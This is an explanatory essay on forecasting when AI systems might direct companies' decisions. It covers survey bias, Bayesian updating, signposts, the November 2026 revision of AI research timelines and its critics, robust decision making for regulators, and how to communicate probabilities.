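The survey's average date for the event, 2026, is too early because the analysts left out everyone who answered "never". Leaving out simulation runs in which the event never happens makes the average date too early for the same reason.

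The other items are more informative. Among respondents, 78.2% expected driverless cars to make up 10% of cars on US roads by 2025, 85.5% expected 10% of reading glasses to be connected to the internet, and 67.2% expected people to make more journeys by car sharing than in private cars. None of these came close. Each needed millions of people to change what they owned or how they travelled, whereas an AI system could join a board as soon as one company wanted it there. But the first transplant of a 3D-printed liver, which 76.4% expected by 2025, also needed only one hospital, and it didn't happen because the technology wasn't ready.

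### Do the forecaster's answers agree with one another?

A forecaster can check a forecast for contradictions before any of the predicted events happen. The chance of AI direction by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035, and the chance that AI will direct at least one company worth over $1 trillion can't be higher than the chance that it will direct at least one worth over $1 billion.

Less obvious contradictions appear when someone answers related questions separately. Say a forecaster gives AI direction by 2035 a 33% chance. Some weeks later, they give a 45% chance that a US state lets AI agents manage companies by 2030. They also say that AI direction by 2035 has a 50% chance if this happens and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The three later estimates imply a 39% chance of AI direction by 2035 (0.45 × 50% + 0.55 × 30%) rather than 33%, so at least one of the four numbers has to change.

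Forecasts should also be consistent over time. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold next year, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who is sure that their probability will be higher next year should raise it now.

The range of possible dates should usually narrow as evidence arrives, but it can widen. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that if AI seems further off than expected, the probability spreads over more years and the forecasters may become less certain.

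A forecast with a fixed deadline should also change when nothing happens. In the two-world example, the chance of AI direction was about 7% by the end of 2030 and 33% by the end of 2035. If 2030 ends without it and there is no other news, the chance by the end of 2035 falls to (33 − 7) / (100 − 7), or about 28%.

Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast accurate. For example, a person could give every version of the event a 99% chance by 2027 without contradicting themselves.

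### Forecasters expected too little AI progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

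| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
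| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

The errors are largest for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and smaller for outcomes that depend on how people and firms respond. Converting the percentages to odds makes them comparable. Going from 32% to 94% on FrontierMath multiplies the odds by 33, while going from 4% to 5.7% of work tasks multiplies them by less than 1.5.

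This evidence is only suggestive. The review has few measures of adoption and none of legal change, and "no large effect on GDP" is an easy forecast to get right over 18 months. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, though the selection did not favor him, since his own were among the least accurate.

Forecasters of AI direction should therefore probably move their dates for AI competence earlier, but move their dates for action by boards and legislatures by less. The 2015 respondents overestimated adoption over ten years, the opposite of the mistake Todd found. A legislature that meets from January to June will keep that schedule even if models improve faster than expected. If competence arrives early, the wait for a track record may make up a larger share of the total delay.

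If AI progresses faster than forecast, AI systems could still end up directing companies' decisions earlier than forecast, for two reasons. Owners would gain more from handing decisions to much better systems, which would give them a reason to hurry. And where executives simply approve whatever an AI system proposes, faster progress could lead to AI direction almost immediately.

### How far should one piece of news move the forecast?

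Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. It multiplies the old odds by how much more likely the news is under one hypothesis than under the other:

New odds = old odds × P(news | fast world) / P(news | slow world)

In the two-world example, the fast world had a 40% chance, or odds of 2 to 3. Suppose an AI-run firm reports four profitable quarters in a row, which had a probability of 0.6 in the fast world and 0.2 in the slow one. The report is three times as likely in the fast world, so the odds triple to 2 to 1, and the fast world's weight rises to 0.67. All five steps are in place by the end of 2035 in 77.4% of fast worlds and 3.1% of slow ones, so the new forecast is:

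0.67 × 77.4% + 0.33 × 3.1% = 53%

The forecast rose from 33% to 53% because the firm made four quarterly profits. If it had failed to, the fast world's weight would have fallen to 0.25 and the forecast to 22%. Before the result, the chance of success was 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%. The average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, has to equal the original forecast, and it does: 0.36 × 53% + 0.64 × 22% ≈ 33%. So a forecaster who would raise the figure after a success has to be willing to lower it after a failure.

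The updated forecast depends heavily on the two probabilities, which are guesses. If the report had a probability of 0.4 in the slow world instead of 0.2, the forecast would rise only to 40%. It is therefore best to write both down before the result is known, when there is less temptation to choose them to suit a conclusion.

Publicity makes a bigger difference. If ten firms were trying and only a success would reach the news, the relevant probability is that at least one succeeds. That is almost 100% in the fast world and 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, in the slow world, so news of a success raises the forecast only from 33% to 35%. A trial registered in advance therefore gives forecasters much more evidence than a press release issued at the end.

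Another mistake is to count one cause twice. Suppose a second firm, using the same model in the same kind of business, also reports four profitable quarters. Tripling the odds again would raise the forecast from 53% to 67%. But if the second success was almost certain given the first, it is equally likely in both worlds and the forecast should not change.

### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would change the forecast by a stated amount. The table gives one signpost for each prerequisite, with invented probabilities. Each row starts from a forecast of 33% and assumes the forecaster has learnt nothing else.

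| Prerequisite | Signpost | Chance in fast and slow worlds | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | What not to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | By the end of 2028, auditors find that three AI-run businesses matched similar firms for two years | 50%, 15% | 54% | 24% | Higher scores in simulated companies |
| Dependability | By the end of 2028, an insurer sells cover for decisions that no human approved | 60%, 30% | 46% | 24% | A policy that covers only software faults |
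| Payoff | By the end of 2029, a randomised trial finds higher profits under AI managers, after the cost of the models | 40%, 10% | 57% | 26% | Revenue growth that one firm reports about itself |
| Choice | By the end of 2029, a listed company discloses that an AI system originated most of its board's decisions | 25%, 3% | 66% | 28% | An AI system with a title or a seat |
| Permission | By mid-2028, a US state lets AI agents manage companies | 50%, 35% | 39% | 28% | A bill that nobody has voted on |

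The disclosure by a listed company would move the forecast most because it would be very surprising if AI progress were slow. The new law would move it least, since a state might pass one to attract fees even if AI progress stalled. These changes to the forecast can't simply be added together. An insurer may offer cover because of the same audits that showed competence, so the insurance adds less new evidence after a good audit.

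A predicted milestone that doesn't arrive on time is also evidence, though people often overlook it. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. The horizon didn't reach eight hours by then. It was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster.

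Vague wording can make a signpost useless. Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing long timelines when AI systems can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when they substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI agents had arguably passed the first test by March 2026, at least on software that was easy to check. Whether they have passed the second depends on whether collaborating on work counts as substantially automating it, because in August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development but led or collaborated on over 90%.

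Signposts based on tests also become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release and then can't measure further progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Audited accounts, insurance prices and court records should stay useful for longer.

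### A large revision in November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are about AI research, not companies, but they show how revision works in practice because the forecasters publish their reasons for each change.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that newer data suggested METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, not the five and a half he had assumed. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. Outsiders could not have predicted this second change from the data, because he changed the required horizon and not the measurement.

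In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters said that an obviously accelerating time-horizon trend would move the forecast dates even earlier, and that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would also be significant. By August, Lifland and colleagues had come to prefer forecasting from programmer speedup, but their dates had moved only slightly.

Lifland and colleagues made the large change on November 10, to their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of the group, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top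 experts at virtually every task before 2028.

Their most important evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they derived the 1.7-fold speedup, which their August model had given less than a 4% chance. That pace was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, which had looked too fast in February.

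When a result is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a rival model with faster progress had given the speedup a 50% chance. An accurate measurement would favour the rival by 50 to 4, or 12.5 to 1. But if there is a 20% chance that the measurement would have come out this high whatever the true speedup, the two models' probabilities of the measured result become 60% and 23%, and the ratio falls to 2.6 to 1. So how much to revise the forecast depends largely on how much people trust METR's estimate.

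*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the limits of METR's acceleration estimate. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

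Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several methods, which gave medians or central dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. If those numbers are too high, most of the methods will be wrong.

### What the critics say

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the most detailed case against the revision, though he had largely endorsed METR's findings earlier that month. He argues that Anthropic's computing power for experiments probably grew faster than usual, and that METR did not rule this out as a cause of faster progress. If it grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. Faster growth seems likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good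 reason to give them more computing power.

He also doubts that AI speeds up Anthropic's staff as much as they report. In informal polls on Slack, the reported speedup reached 12 times in October. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times.

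*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation put the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at 26.7 hours in September. OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. This gap is a strong reason not to treat benchmark hours as hours of office work. It is weaker evidence against the November revision, because Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic and real workloads may include tasks that nobody could complete.

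Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts part of the revision and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, but that they should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of development. Someone who had believed the companies then would have learned little from METR in November.

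Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating towards superintelligence. In an earlier version, Davidson argues that if progress really has become faster and AI did not cause it, AI must have become easier to improve for some other reason, so sceptics would still have a reason to expect faster progress.

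Tadepalli's broadest objection matters most for forecasting when AI could direct companies. He points out that METR measured only the automation of AI research, so people who expected a bottleneck between that and general superintelligence have learnt nothing about the bottleneck. Directing a company is further still from what METR measured, because boards, lenders and courts also have to accept an AI in that role.

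In the two-world example, a forecaster might treat the November news as evidence about competence alone, and raise the probability of competence from 95% to 99% in the fast world and from 50% to 80% in the slow one. The chance of AI direction by the end of 2035 would rise only from 33% to 35%. If the forecaster instead treated the news as evidence that we are in the fast world, and raised that world's weight from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance would rise to 48%. The larger increase is justified only if faster AI research also makes willing boards and accommodating laws more likely. It might make them less likely, since Lifland and colleagues responded to their own forecast by calling for a pause.

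## How should such a forecast be communicated?

A forecaster who publishes only the 35% or only the 48% from the November example hides the judgement behind that figure. Publishing neither, however, would leave regulators and investors to guess. What to publish depends partly on how uncertain each step is.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds or can work them out from many similar cases, from uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual to have a record of similar cases. A champagne maker faces risk when bottles burst, because he can't tell which ones will but knows roughly how many, and can treat them as an ordinary cost. Knight thought most business decisions involved uncertainty.

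*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) describes a more severe case, deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, which model describes the situation, what probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) places deep uncertainty at the far end of a scale that begins with a future clear enough to plan for. At that end, people can list many plausible futures without knowing how likely each is, or cannot even list them.

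The five prerequisites belong at different points on this scale. Permission in Delaware is the most ordinary, because forecasters know how a bill becomes law and can count the votes. A randomised trial could measure the payoff, and insurers' claims records would eventually show how dependable AI systems are. Competence is harder to forecast, since no accepted model predicts success at running a company from success at software.

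Choice is the clearest case of deep uncertainty. People who expect institutions to set the pace use a different model from people who expect competition to set it, and the two models give very different forecasts for 2030. People also disagree about whether AI direction would be good. That disagreement need not affect the forecast date, but it makes agreeing on a response harder.

### Should forecasters give probabilities at all?

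The best argument for giving a probability is that every decision implies one. If a regulator refuses to spend $10 million on preparations that would prevent a $100 million loss, it is acting as if the chance of that loss is below 10%. Stating the probability lets other people check that judgement.

The best argument against reporting a single number is that it can average models that have nothing in common. In the two-world example, the 33% forecast combines a 77% chance in the fast world with a 3% chance in the slow one, and a plan designed for a one-in-three chance might suit neither world.

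Readers of a forecast need to see the possible outcomes as well as the odds, because even odds can be compatible with a clear win for either side. For the 2024 US presidential election, a forecast quoted in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) gave each candidate about an even chance but allowed for polling errors. If the polls were as wrong as in 2020, Donald Trump would win all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes, and if they overestimated his margin by four points everywhere, Kamala Harris would win all seven and 319 votes. Trump went on to win with 312 votes.

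Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and more time preparing for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and neglected, as defence planners do for a conflict over Taiwan. They also point out that decision-makers can't learn from a 20% forecast whether their own actions would change it. That is a good reason to publish conditional forecasts, such as the chance of AI direction with and without a new law. But calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of probability, and a regulator that can prepare only two contingency plans needs some way to choose between scenarios.

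### Choosing a rule without agreeing on the odds

Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed, means looking for an option that does acceptably in many possible futures, even if it isn't the best one in the most likely future. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 large firms and is deciding whether to require human approval of major company decisions. The figures in this example are invented.

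The first step is to list the options:

- **No rule.**
- **Signature:** a named person approves every major decision, at a cost of $0.1 million a year per firm.
- **Audited approval:** on a sample of decisions, that person also records a choice before seeing the AI system's proposal, and auditors check the results. This costs each firm $2 million a year.
- **Staged rule:** every firm reports its origination share and override rate, for $0.2 million a year. Only firms under AI direction need audited approval, for another $2 million each.

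The second step is to estimate how each option would turn out in many possible futures. AI might direct 5, 100 or 400 of the firms. Its bad decisions might cost workers, customers and creditors an average of $2 million or $40 million a year per firm. The people who approve its proposals might be attentive or inattentive. Combining these possibilities gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 futures.

Signatures prevent 60% of the harm if the approvers are attentive and 5% if they are not. Audited approval prevents 80%. The staged rule prevents 70%, because some firms will misreport. In the future with 400 firms, costly errors and inattentive approvers, the harm without any rule is 400 × $40 million = $16 billion. The staged rule would cost $0.2 billion for reporting and $0.8 billion for audited approval, and would leave 30% of the harm, or $4.8 billion, for a total of $5.8 billion.

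The third step is to find the futures in which each option fails. Here, an option fails if it costs over $1 billion a year more than the best option in the same future.

| Option | Futures where it is cheapest | Futures where it fails | Largest excess cost | Conditions for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 4 | $10.8 billion | Costly errors at 100 or more firms |
| Signature | 3 | 3 | $10.1 billion | Costly errors at 400 firms, or at 100 with inattentive approvers |
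| Audited approval | 2 | 10 | $2.0 billion | All futures except costly errors at 400 firms |
| Staged rule | 2 | 0 | $0.8 billion | None of the 12 |

The fourth step is to choose a rule. The staged rule is rarely the cheapest, but it doesn't fail in any of the scenarios considered. The regulator should then look for conditions that would make it fail. With costly errors at 400 firms, the rule would fail if it prevented less than 67.5% of the harm, which could happen with only slightly more misreporting than expected. The regulator could add spot checks and run the calculation again.

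Probabilities become useful again at this point. Compared with no rule, the staged rule costs at most $0.44 billion more in the eight futures where having no rule is acceptable, and saves at least $2.4 billion in the other four. Its expected cost is lower whenever the combined chance of those four is above 0.44 / (0.44 + 2.4), or 15.5%. Two officials who put that chance at 25% and 60% could therefore both support the staged rule without settling their disagreement.

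The result still depends on what the regulator includes. These futures leave out any profit firms lose because human approval slows them down. An official who believes a person should answer for every mass layoff, whatever the cost, would also reject a comparison made only in dollars.

### What did the experts' 23% mean?

Readers can misunderstand the results of even a careful survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) gives the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, who make monthly forecasts about AI. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid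 progress, although the question had asked for a share of panellists rather than a probability.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected that the report had dropped the words "best matching", and later that a share of a panel is not a probability. In an election forecast, for example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote, with a standard error of four points, has about an 89% chance of winning.

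An example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how far an expert's probability for an outcome can be from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, which is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that the panel used. Under absolute-error scoring, the best answer would be 20%.

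Inferring an expert's probability of rapid progress from their answer is just as uncertain. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answers 23% believes there is a 4% chance of rapid progress. If instead 60% of the panel would recognise rapid progress when it happened and nobody would choose it by mistake, the same answer implies a 38% chance.

The institute asked the unusual question because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the error did not much affect the main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair for a report with 18 questions. But this was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, so it was one of the questions readers were most likely to quote.

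The institute reworded the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly, but it doesn't fix answers from people who misread the question. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did. titotal recommends asking directly for the chance of rapid progress and adding a separate question that can be scored. The economists' survey described earlier came closer, because it asked for a probability.

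### The most likely year and the median

The title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes a year that many readers took as the date the team expected. That year was the mode, the single most likely year, and the medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team started writing but had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031.

The mode comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and a smaller chance in each later year. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, but there is an 80% chance the event won't happen then. The median is 2030, the first year by which the total chance passes 50%.

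The team had explained this from the start, but the title was much easier to remember than the explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post by one of the team's members, called 2027 the modal prediction and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland later said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had wanted the scenario to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

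The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the forecasters' new estimates with the old mode. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was December 2030. Measured from the middle of 2027, that looks like a delay of almost three and a half years, but his median had moved by only about two and a half. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's assumptions.

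The team added a note about modes and medians to the scenario in November 2025. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave their revised forecast the headline "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text gives probabilities and assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the headline leaves out both, so anyone who reads only the headline will again remember a year.

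### How readers take words and ranges

Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but people interpret them very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant about a 65% chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

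Adding numbers to probability phrases helps if readers can't miss them. Wintle and colleagues tested this with 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), using the official US intelligence scale. Readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time without guidance, and 66% of the time when the numerical range appeared in brackets after each phrase. Putting the scale behind a link or a pop-up made little difference.

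In five experiments with 5,780 people in total, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when they expressed it in words instead of numbers. This may partly reassure forecasters who worry that a wide range will make them look ignorant, but the experiments concerned facts such as migration figures, and trust might fall further for a forecast that spans decades. A range also needs a central estimate. Dieckmann and colleagues (2015) found that readers differ in how they picture the values inside a range, and that more of them see the middle as likelier when they are given a best estimate.

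The format matters most for very small chances. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. A LEAP author replied that this is a problem of measuring low probabilities, not of wording in general. That problem would still affect a low-probability forecast, such as one that AI will direct a trillion-dollar company next year.

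A forecast can also change what people do. Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* warns that probability forecasts may make people less likely to vote. If a forecast confidently gives a date when AI could direct companies' decisions, boards that already fear missing out could treat that date as a deadline.

### A model statement

The statement below uses the invented two-world figures, plus an invented 20% chance that the event never happens. It shows what to include and is not an estimate.

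> As of December 5, 2026, the probability that at least one listed company worth over $1 billion will have been under AI direction, as defined in published resolution criteria, is 7% by the end of 2030, 33% by the end of 2035 and 48% by the end of 2040. There is a 20% chance that it never happens. The median is in the early 2040s, and the 80% range starts in 2031 and has no upper end. The most important assumption is that AI progress stays fast and no scandal frightens boards or legislators, which has a 40% chance of holding. If it holds, the chance by the end of 2035 is 77%. If not, it is 3%. The 2035 figure rises to 66% if a listed company discloses by the end of 2029 that an AI system originated most of its board's decisions, and falls to 28% if none does. The next review is in March 2027, or within two weeks of such a disclosure.

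A fixed review date stops the forecaster from revising only after exciting news. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned quarterly updates for the same kind of forecast. If several people contribute, they should also state whether a range of probabilities reflects disagreement among them or each person's own uncertainty.

Journalists will shorten any statement this long, so the forecaster should write the short version too: "There is about a one-in-three chance that AI will be directing a large listed company by the end of 2035, and a slightly less than even chance that it will be by 2040." That sentence gives two dates and two probabilities, so it is harder to reduce to a single year.
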